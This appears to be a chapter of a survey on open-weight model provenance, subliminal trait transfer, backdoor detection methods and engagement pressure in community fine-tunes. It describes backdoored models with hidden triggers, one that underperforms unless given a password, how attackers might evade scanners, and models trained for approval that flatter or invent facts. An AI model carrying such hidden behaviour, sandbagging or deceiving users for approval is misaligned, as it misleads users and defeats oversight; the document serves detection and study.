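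On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents. When it identified a parent, it was right 90% to 95% of the time.

Those results come from models of at most 4 billion parameters, smaller than many that people run at home. Nobody in the experiment was trying to hide a model's origin, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a maker who knew about the test could alter the model's outputs to defeat it. The test can also miss a real relationship after heavy fine-tuning, or wrongly indicate one between models trained on similar data.

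A merged model is harder to trace because it has several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by returning a set of possible parents instead of a single answer. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees

Pr(all true parents are in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.05, the set would omit a true parent at most 5% of the time. But this guarantee applies only to candidates the tester included, and the set may also contain unrelated models.

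Lineage tests are most useful after someone finds a fault in a base model, because they can help identify other models that may have inherited it. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular fine-tune is safe. Standard tests mostly missed the faults in the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. A model like these could have a valid signature, a correctly identified parent and an accurate model card full of good scores. Finding such faults would require testing the behaviour itself, and even that could miss a backdoor.

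### Traits that pass through training data

A record that named every parent model could still omit part of a model's ancestry, because models also learn from text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an example, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat that experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

In one case, the researchers used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the system prompt or the word "cat", but it became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

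Cloud and colleagues saw this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. They explain that when the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves its weights toward the teacher's in other respects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect appears most consistently when both come from the same model.

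Nief and colleagues found that this transfer of preferences worked for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had reported, but was fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a copy of itself with a preference for wolves. The model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and afterwards 50.4% of the time with Qwen's default system prompt and 97.9% with one that identified it as ChatGPT. The model trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without a system prompt.

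The effect also depended on LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It was strongest when the added set was moderate in size, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This is only partly reassuring for people who download community fine-tunes, because LoRA is popular with makers who can't afford full retraining.

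Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that LoRA is necessary. They transferred a preference to a small model, Pythia-160M, while retraining all its weights. They also found that a preference could transfer between a teacher and student with different base models, although the effect was much weaker. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and how large the increase was in those cases.

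| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

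Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies explain some of the effect. A teacher with a favourite animal uses certain numbers more often than other models do. When the researchers replaced its sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so something else must also matter there. Whatever the cause, a person searching the data for suspicious words would find nothing to remove.

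A trait can spread between models through scores as well as text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model entirely on its own outputs, scored by a judge model. Under some conditions, the student picked up the judge's hidden trait from the scores alone.

Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and neither Nief and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested flattery. A model trained on a flattering chatbot's replies can also learn flattery by imitation, which is probably more common. Subliminal learning matters because it limits what filtering can do. Suppose a hobbyist tells a model to play a devoted companion, has it write thousands of ordinary-looking examples, deletes the affectionate ones and trains the same model on the rest. Some of the devotion might survive. A parent tag would correctly identify the base model, but a later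 user would also need to know which model wrote the examples and what instructions it had.

### The same chain inside one company

The company behind a closed service controls every step from training data to chat window and can keep records of each one. OpenAI, for example, was able to list the changes that went into the flattering GPT-4o update and restore an earlier version within days. A user with a complaint also knows which company to contact, whereas the maker of a merged model may be known only by an account name that nobody has used for a year.

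Laufer and colleagues note that a fully closed model's weights, code and training data are all hidden from outsiders. Users never receive the model, so they cannot compute its hash and depend on the company to tell them when it changes. Secrecy also affects which models researchers study. Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning most reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues concentrated on open ones because OpenAI does not explain how its fine-tuning service works.

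Lineage tests are a partial exception, since they need only a model's answers. In principle, they could show whether a hosted service that advertises its own model is running a fine-tune of an open one, though hidden instructions or filters between the user and the model could interfere with the result.

Self-hosters can also download the developer's own release, verify its signature if there is one, and quantize it at home, so that they don't depend on anyone else to fine-tune, merge or repackage the model. They still depend on the software that runs the model and on a developer whose training data is probably secret, but they and others can test the file for as long as they like.

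## Hidden behaviours in shared weights and how well they are detected

Even a model with a valid signature and an honest model card can contain a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a fine-tuned model could give even-handed advice on every other subject but praise one brand of running shoe whenever someone mentions knee pain. The user would probably never notice, since it is normal for a chatbot to recommend shoes to someone with sore knees.

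Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows two policies:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the input, y is the reply and T is the trigger. T can be an exact phrase, a topic, a tone or a claim about who the user is. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of harmless backdoors, fixed sequences of tokens made small models continue English text in French or German.

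Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because nearly all test questions lack the trigger. If the trigger topic comes up in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. Even if it did, the tester would see only one plausible shoe recommendation.

Hidden behaviours can arise without an attacker. Williams and colleagues, for example, produced targeted manipulation by training on simulated ratings. An attacker may also introduce them by uploading a tampered model or planting text that a developer later trains on. More training does not reliably remove these behaviours. Microsoft cites experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

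### Getting a model to recite its trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for people who have a model's weights but know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training text.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks words. The backdoored models often recited the examples that had created the backdoor, and did so more accurately than they recited ordinary training examples.

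The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It takes its candidate triggers from the largest group.

To rank these candidates, the scanner places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

A lower score is more suspicious. L_attention is low when the rest of the prompt draws very little on the candidate, which suggests the model is processing the candidate separately. L_entropy is low when the candidate makes the model's next words unusually predictable. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

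Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on more prompts, such as asking for the capital of France. It flags the model if any candidate makes the replies to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for programming tasks, more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

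Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose trigger made them repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and five of the six trained to write insecure code. In the cases it missed, either the recurring fragments did not include the trigger or the trigger did not rank among the top ten candidates.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm. That is encouraging but doesn't establish a low error rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On Hugging Face, which has three million models, even a 1% error rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

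Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker who knew about the method might adapt to it. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is slightly overstated, because the researchers used different scoring weights for the two behaviours and designed a separate final test for each.

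The running-shoe model would probably pass, because its recommendations would vary in wording and neither final test measures favouritism towards a brand. Someone could design a test that did, but they would first have to suspect it. Files packaged with the weights can also carry malicious instructions, so checking the weights alone is not enough.

### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a trigger defined by meaning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. When they had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's experiments, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the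 recited outputs on average, depending on the model and task.

The researchers ran only part of the scanner, using a single randomness setting and stopping after 30 tokens. But the scanner's next step looks for recurring fragments, and only one of the 512 texts was relevant, so that step would have almost nothing to find.

Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a trusted one. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns how the suspect handles everyday requests but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run a wider range of prompts through both models and measure how much the activations differ:

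s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_trusted(x), h_suspect(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect model processes a prompt in a way the trusted model did not learn. The researchers can compute the score without seeing the suspect model's reply.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each model. These are some of the groups that stood out:

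| Hidden behaviour | High-scoring group of prompts | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter obsessives | Harry Potter in general | 6.2 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in acute distress | The recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Favours redistribution when someone claiming a federal job asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

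Prompts similar to the trigger can expose a backdoor without activating it. For example, a general question about Harry Potter scored far above average even though it did not produce a Voldemort quotation.

The romantic model is the closest of these to manipulation, because it exploits people at a vulnerable moment. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that someone reading its replies could mistake the behaviour for ordinary sycophancy. Prompts about a serious family diagnosis or a financial crisis also scored highly, so an auditor would see a pattern of distress even without knowing how the model responded to it.

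The auditor still has to interpret that pattern, because the method only produces a ranking. The researchers also made the task easier by including a few groups they knew were close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a trusted model and enough computing power to fine-tune it.

To test whether an attacker could evade the method, the researchers trained versions of the Harry Potter model to look normal. The telltale group's rank fell from first to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then fired on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tested only one backdoor this way, so the trade-off may not hold for others.

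The method also cannot detect a behaviour that is always present. If a model flatters everyone, the trusted model learns the flattery from the everyday prompts, and the difference between the two models disappears. Ordinary sycophancy tests are better at detecting constant flattery. A model can pass either kind of test while failing the other.

Knowing a model's hidden behaviour may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known hidden behaviour and tried to find its trigger, which was defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

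### Detection in much larger models

The longest research effort on this problem is TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, compares two main approaches. The first looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast but works much less well on large models, because the backdoor's traces become too faint. The second, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

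PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion tool, achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, roughly half of them backdoored. This means that if one backdoored model and one clean model were picked at random, the backdoored one would be rated as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

These were mostly much simpler systems than chatbots. BAIT, the winning tool in the programme's two rounds on large language models, searches for the reply a backdoor produces rather than the trigger that activates it. It assumes that the backdoor always produces the same reply, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected backdoors in fewer of their models than its developers' results had suggested.

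TrojAI researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a trigger from a language model's activations. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993, but the researchers had trained the probes on labelled examples of the trigger. Such probes could help block a known trigger but would not find an unknown one.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are still an unsolved security problem, and that traditional detection is infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. That seems too pessimistic for fixed trigger phrases in models of up to 14 billion parameters, because Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search by using candidate phrases generated by the model itself. The conclusion is more convincing for very large models and for triggers that depend on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can reliably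 remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, so a user who finds one may have to discard the file.

A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street gives some idea of how hard it is to detect backdoors in full-size models. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the complete weights, online access to the models' replies and activations, and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another contestant reports that prompting failed but that they then made progress with methods that use a model's internals. The contestant adds that an average user could not run models this large.

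*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model. The first 15 digits of pi triggered it, though just mentioning pi often worked too. Three people fully solved one of the three large models. When given a starting board from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid, that model worked out the next position. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas someone choosing a model to download doesn't know whether it has one.

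### Testing a model only through its replies

People who cannot inspect a model's activations can still look for odd behaviour in its text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes "self-feeding", in which the tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends each reply back to the model as the next prompt. The text may drift towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. After a plain request for help, one backdoored model began asking about the user's data and set off its own backdoor on the sixth step.

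Hasan and Hossain tried this on six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and their clean versions. They used 20 starting prompts for each and stopped after ten steps.

| Result | Self-feeding | Repeating the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts that exposed a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| False alarms on clean models | 2 of 120 prompts | 0 of 120 prompts |

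Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, where ordinary text about surveillance matched the words the researchers were checking for. Counted by model, self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers worked out that limit after seeing the results.

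The test was also easier than detecting a hidden behaviour in practice. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, which makes a model likely to produce similar text. Each backdoor produced an explicit label for an attack, such as data exfiltration. A model trained on a few shoe recommendations among thousands of normal conversations would be much less likely to bring up shoes, and the tester would have no obvious label to look for.

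### Evidence from released models

Researchers or contest organisers made all the backdoored models in these experiments, including two that Microsoft's team downloaded from Hugging Face. The experiments show that such backdoors are possible and measure how well detectors find them, but they do not measure how many public models contain one.

Some released models appear to treat certain topics differently. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, which has no known backdoor. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about politically sensitive topics in China had the largest difference on one of their two measures, at 4.4 standard deviations above average. The same group was in the top 5% for a DeepSeek model of similar size, where the signal was weaker. It scored below average for Llama 2, which was used as a comparison.

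The Qwen result suggests that post-training changed how the model handles these topics. It doesn't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately, and it measures a difference in activations rather than a slant in the answers. Still, people who download the model get whatever effects that difference has, even if nobody filters their conversations. Unlike the running-shoe user, they can investigate it fairly easily, because the topics are well known and they can compare the answers with another model's.

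Political words in a request may also affect answers that have little to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* links such words to less secure code from DeepSeek-R1. A smaller version with 70 billion parameters often showed more extreme biases than the full model. A link like this could come from sabotage or be an unintended effect of training.

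Models pick up such links by accident fairly easily. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. tushard found that one of Jane Street's models wrote less secure password checks when its system prompt gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This looked very much like a planted backdoor, but it wasn't the one Jane Street had planted. To confirm a real case, investigators would therefore need both a strange reply that can be reproduced and evidence of where the behaviour came from, such as the training data, which the makers of most fine-tunes don't publish.

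A lack of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring either, because rarely downloaded models get little scrutiny and users would not notice a well-made backdoor.

How much a clean scan should reassure someone depends on the kind of backdoor. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of a group of fine-tunes had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88% of backdoors and never flagged a clean model, a model that passed would still have about a 0.12% chance of having one. If the backdoors were triggered by a topic and the scanner caught only 10% of them, that chance would be 0.9%.

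### Closed models can hide the same things

A closed model may also learn a backdoor, either from poisoned web pages or from its own developer. Outsiders cannot check for one with Microsoft's scanner or activation-matched fine-tuning, because both need access to the model's internals. They could try self-feeding, which needs only text replies, but the company's filters or standing instructions might change the results.

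The developer of a closed model is better placed than outsiders to find and prevent hidden behaviours, because it can scan the weights, search the training data and limit who can change either. This protects users against tampering by outsiders, but not against a developer that wants the hidden behaviour.

Such a company would hardly need a backdoor. It could tell the model in the system prompt to recommend a particular shoe to people with knee pain, and Jiang and colleagues found that most models follow such instructions. The company could also delete the instruction before an investigation, leaving no trace in the weights. People who run a model themselves control the system prompt, so a sponsor would have to put the preference in the weights or the software around them, where others with the same files could look for it.

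Researchers can also test a downloaded model with detection methods developed after its release. But so far, the published detectors have worked best on small models with simple, fixed triggers.

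## Engagement pressure in community fine-tunes and small deployments

Engagement pressure can affect a start-up with a dozen employees, a hobbyist who shares a fine-tune and a person running a model alone, as well as very large companies that train chatbots on their users' reactions. Each of them picks some models or replies over others, and the criteria they use can favour flattery.

### A small company building on open weights

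Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview with the company's founder, William Beauchamp, describes a start-up of 11 people with 1.4 million daily users. Beauchamp first made bots that offered news and recipes, but nobody wanted them. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted company and fun more than information, and noticed that they loved getting compliments from an AI.

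*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai made its chatbots more engaging. The company used GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. It left this model's weights unchanged and trained a separate reward model on users' past behaviour. The reward model predicted whether a person would keep talking after a given reply, and whether they would press the button that asks for a different one. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

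Irvine and colleagues report that adding a reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30% in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users. The two figures come from different tests, although the paper's summary links them. The team compared three small reward models over 30 days, and the one with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
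|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected did more to bring them back than choosing replies that kept them talking, so some of the gain in retention may have come from better replies. The team did not measure flattery or whether users were better off, and the paper is unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results. It is still good evidence that a small company can put strong engagement pressure on an open model using little compute. Each reward model in the 30-day test had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot.

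Someone who downloaded the GPT-J fine-tune by itself would have avoided that pressure, because it came from the filter. But Chai soon began training its chatbots' weights toward engagement too. According to its product timeline, Chai used reinforcement learning in May 2023 to make chat sessions less likely to end. Chai reports that training on users' preferences raised engagement by 20% in March 2024, that a newer method added 15% a year later, and that larger models raised both screen time and revenue by 25% in December 2025. Chai does not explain in the timeline how it measured these gains.

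### Fine-tunes ranked by an app's users

In April 2023 Chai launched Chaiverse, a programme that let outside developers compete for its users' approval. Developers fine-tuned a small model, put it on Hugging Face and submitted it to Chai, which ran it on its own servers and made it available in the app, where users rated its replies. Chai gave developers these ratings and users' written comments, and offered the developers at the top of a public leaderboard a share of $1 million.

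Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai tested each model with 5,000 users. Chai had previously waited 30 days to see whether a new model brought people back. The ratings cut that wait to about three hours, which let it test 20 to 50 models a day. Faster testing lets a company select much more strongly for whatever the ratings reward, whether that is good writing or flattery.

In a white paper, Chai (2024) called user engagement, which it calculated from screen time, its "north-star metric." By then developers had submitted 1,211 models. Chai found that a combination of the best ones produced 68% more engagement on day 30 than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to Chai's *Introducing: Chaiverse-v0.0.1 65B*, a model built from community submissions became the default for all app users.

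Developers' models could serve Chai's goal even if the developers didn't share it. A developer might want to make a better storyteller, but the leaderboard would still rank the model by how much Chai's users liked it. Unless the developer kept the Hugging Face copy private, anyone could download the same file and run it at home, so a person with no connection to Chai could end up with a model that its developer had adjusted to please Chai's users.

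Chai is still in business. It advertised annual recurring revenue of $100 million in July 2026, while its app was in Apple's App Store review process (Chai, 2026), and was recruiting engineers in October (Chai, 2026). The status of Chaiverse is less clear. Chai's timeline, which runs to December 2025, does not mention the programme, and the company describes the hundreds of models it serves as trained in-house. Outside submissions have probably become less important, but Chai does not seem to have announced the programme's end.

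### What a hobbyist gets instead of revenue

Most people who share a fine-tune never enter a contest like this, and many earn nothing from their work, though they may still want people to use it. Chai reports on the Chaiverse website that it tried paying developers, but that feedback, recognition and the satisfaction of building a popular model attracted more submissions. Chai has an interest in believing this, since recognition costs it less than prizes, but it plausibly explains why people give models away.

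The table lists what each kind of reward could encourage. The last column is inferred from how the rewards work, because nobody seems to have measured their effect on hobbyists.

| What the maker gets | When users give it | What it could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Before they have talked to the model | A familiar name, an appealing description, high test scores |
| Likes and comments | Often after a short trial | A good first impression |
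| A place on a leaderboard | After rating or comparing replies | Replies that please people at once |
| Donations | Often after longer use | Attachment to the model, or gratitude to the maker |
| Fees from paid hosting | Every time they use it, or every month | Heavy use, or reluctance to cancel |

Only the last of these closely resembles the commercial pressure on a hosted service, and a maker who charges for hosting is running a small hosted service. The other rewards provide much less information about how people use the model. A hobbyist can see that 3,000 people downloaded a model, but not how long they talked to it or whether they came back the next day. Without that data, a hobbyist would have trouble maximizing the time people spend with the model, even if they wanted to. Chaiverse mattered partly because it supplied that data.

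A fine-tune can hold people's attention even if its maker never had data on user behaviour. Irvine and colleagues also tested Pygmalion, a community fine-tune of GPT-J for conversation. With no reward model, people's conversations with Pygmalion were 16.4% longer than with Chai's own fine-tune. Adding Chai's reward model lengthened conversations by 36.9% with Chai's fine-tune and by 54.3% with Pygmalion, both measured against Chai's fine-tune alone. Switching to Pygmalion therefore had nearly half as much effect as adding a reward model trained on millions of examples of user behaviour.

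The team did not investigate why people talked to Pygmalion for longer. Better storytelling would lengthen conversations just as more flattery would. There seems to be no survey of what the makers of popular role-play and companion fine-tunes train them to do, and few makers publish the data that would show it. There is certainly demand for role-play, which is one of the heaviest uses of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of hosted models.

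### Training a small model to win over an audience

A hobbyist without users can train a model on simulated ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 characters. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most characters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

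The training was modest. Each task used 1,024 source texts and a single pass through the data, with LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method. The researchers also told the models to stay faithful to their sources.

The table shows results for the second method. GPT-4o judged whether each text contained the harmful content. The arrows show the change from the original model to the trained one.

| Setting | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
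|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the original model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won against the original model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won against the original model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
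| Social media | Contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed the death toll from 78 to 80. The training did not target invented facts, but the audience preferred texts that happened to contain them.

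The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than it was. The 188.6% increase it reports in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell in the same setting. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Deception and success did not always rise together, since Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won almost no extra customers.

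The simulated audience is a bigger limitation. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary of the study, says the audience was 20 characters from popular films and calls such a small simulated group a significant weakness. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts. Populism and misrepresentation still increased. Averaged across both models and methods, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

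El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions by the trained Llama model and the original. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to them. The test did not show whether people would have punished a claim they knew was false. They might, as El and Zou acknowledge, because real users have outside knowledge.

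The experiment also covers only messages to an audience, such as sales pitches, and a hobbyist's chat model might learn something different from conversations with its users. The result still suggests that a small open model can become less honest when someone trains it for approval, even if that person runs no business and doesn't want to deceive anyone.

Open weights do remove one safeguard, because no provider can reject a training job that someone runs on their own computer. El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, which blocked the election task. They found no comparable restriction on the sales or social media tasks.

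### Choosing a favourite among ten models

Choosing which model to keep is a kind of optimization, even for a person who runs models alone, with no customers or leaderboard. Suppose someone downloads ten fine-tunes, talks to each for an evening and keeps the one they like best. If their ratings of fine-tunes would follow a bell curve, the favourite will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations more likeable to them than the average fine-tune.

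If liking is correlated with sycophancy, the person has also selected for sycophancy without meaning to. With a correlation of ρ (rho) between the two,

expected sycophancy of the favourite = ρ × expected liking of the favourite

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77 standard deviations above average. A model at that level is more sycophantic than about 78% of fine-tunes. The effect grows with the number of models, but more and more slowly.

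| Fine-tunes tried | Liking of the favourite | Sycophancy of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

These are averages. With a correlation of 0.5, the favourite of ten fine-tunes would still be less sycophantic than the average fine-tune about one time in five. The correlation is also an assumption. Evidence from hosted services suggests that it is positive for many people, since users tended to reward agreeable replies, but nobody seems to have measured it for people choosing local models.

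If users' impressions after one evening with a model are partly random, their choices select less strongly between models and so have less effect on sycophancy. But a short trial may also favour flattery in particular, because a compliment is pleasant straight away, while users may need weeks to notice that a model never tells them they are wrong.

The person may be the last of several to make such a choice. A hobbyist might train five versions and release the one they most enjoyed talking to. Users then recommend their favourites, and a newcomer to local models tries only those. If everyone slightly prefers flattery, each choice can further favour flattering models, even though nobody involved has a commercial motive.

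### Training a model on your own ratings

Someone who rates their model's replies and trains it on those ratings can produce a more flattering model than any they could have chosen from those that already exist, and can then repeat the process. This recreates a hosted service's feedback loop with a single user, usually without the other rewards, such as accuracy, that a company balances against ratings.

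The model that Williams and colleagues trained had to identify the few users who would reward harmful advice. If one person trains a model and rewards it for encouraging a bad habit, the training favours this without the model having to distinguish between users.

But one person produces little data. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. On their fitted line, the gain is only about 4% for the smallest dataset, which had 62,000 replies. Someone who rated 50 replies a day would need more than three years to rate that many. This comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because one person's tastes are more consistent than a crowd's and newer training methods may need fewer examples. It still suggests that a few hundred ratings would push a model toward engagement much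 less than a company's logs would.

Home users can select a private chatbot's replies for engagement using data on other people's reactions, even if their own conversations never leave the computer. Chai released the conversations and behavioural labels from its 2023 experiment, along with models and code that can be used for this purpose.

### Choosing a blunter model

People who run their own models can also use this freedom to avoid flattery. If someone enjoys being contradicted, how much they like a model may correlate negatively with how sycophantic it is. At a correlation of −0.3, their favourite of ten fine-tunes would be about 0.46 standard deviations less sycophantic than average. A company that trains one model for millions of people cannot fit it so closely to one person's taste.

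Even someone who likes flattery can allow for it when choosing a model. They could describe the same quarrel to each of the ten models from both sides, discard the five that most often told both people they were right, and then pick a favourite from the rest. In the invented example, if the test measured sycophancy perfectly, the chosen model would be about half a standard deviation less sycophantic than average. The person's liking for it would be about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.54 without the test. An imperfect test would help less.

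Changing the system prompt is easier than retraining. A user can ask the model to point out weaknesses before strengths, or to argue the other side. Such instructions reduce only some kinds of manipulation, and retraining can reduce it further.

This is a real advantage over a hosted app, but it depends on the user wanting an honest model even when honesty is unpleasant. The user who needs a blunt system prompt can also delete it. A hosting company might keep some protection in place against the user's wishes, as OpenAI tried to do when it replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, but nobody can do this for someone who runs the model at home.

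### Dependence and return visits

Some people describe using chatbots more than they want to, and few of the reasons they give depend on the chatbot running on a company's servers. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive use and found three patterns: escaping into role-play, becoming attached to a companion, and asking endless questions. In all three, people could get exactly what they wanted with very little effort.

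A local model offers that too, and may refuse less often. Earlier research that Shen and colleagues review identifies unpredictable replies, empathy and agreeableness, immediate replies, and notifications as features that may encourage addictive use. A local model can have all of these except notifications, which a program could add. But it does avoid some of a company's tactics. Its user can delete the file without seeing a warning like the one from Character.AI, a hosted companion service, which told people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

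The study was not designed to compare local and hosted chatbots. People who post about addiction are not typical users, and some researchers doubt that addiction is the right word. The posts can show how people experience the problem, but not how common it is or whether running a model locally makes it better or worse.

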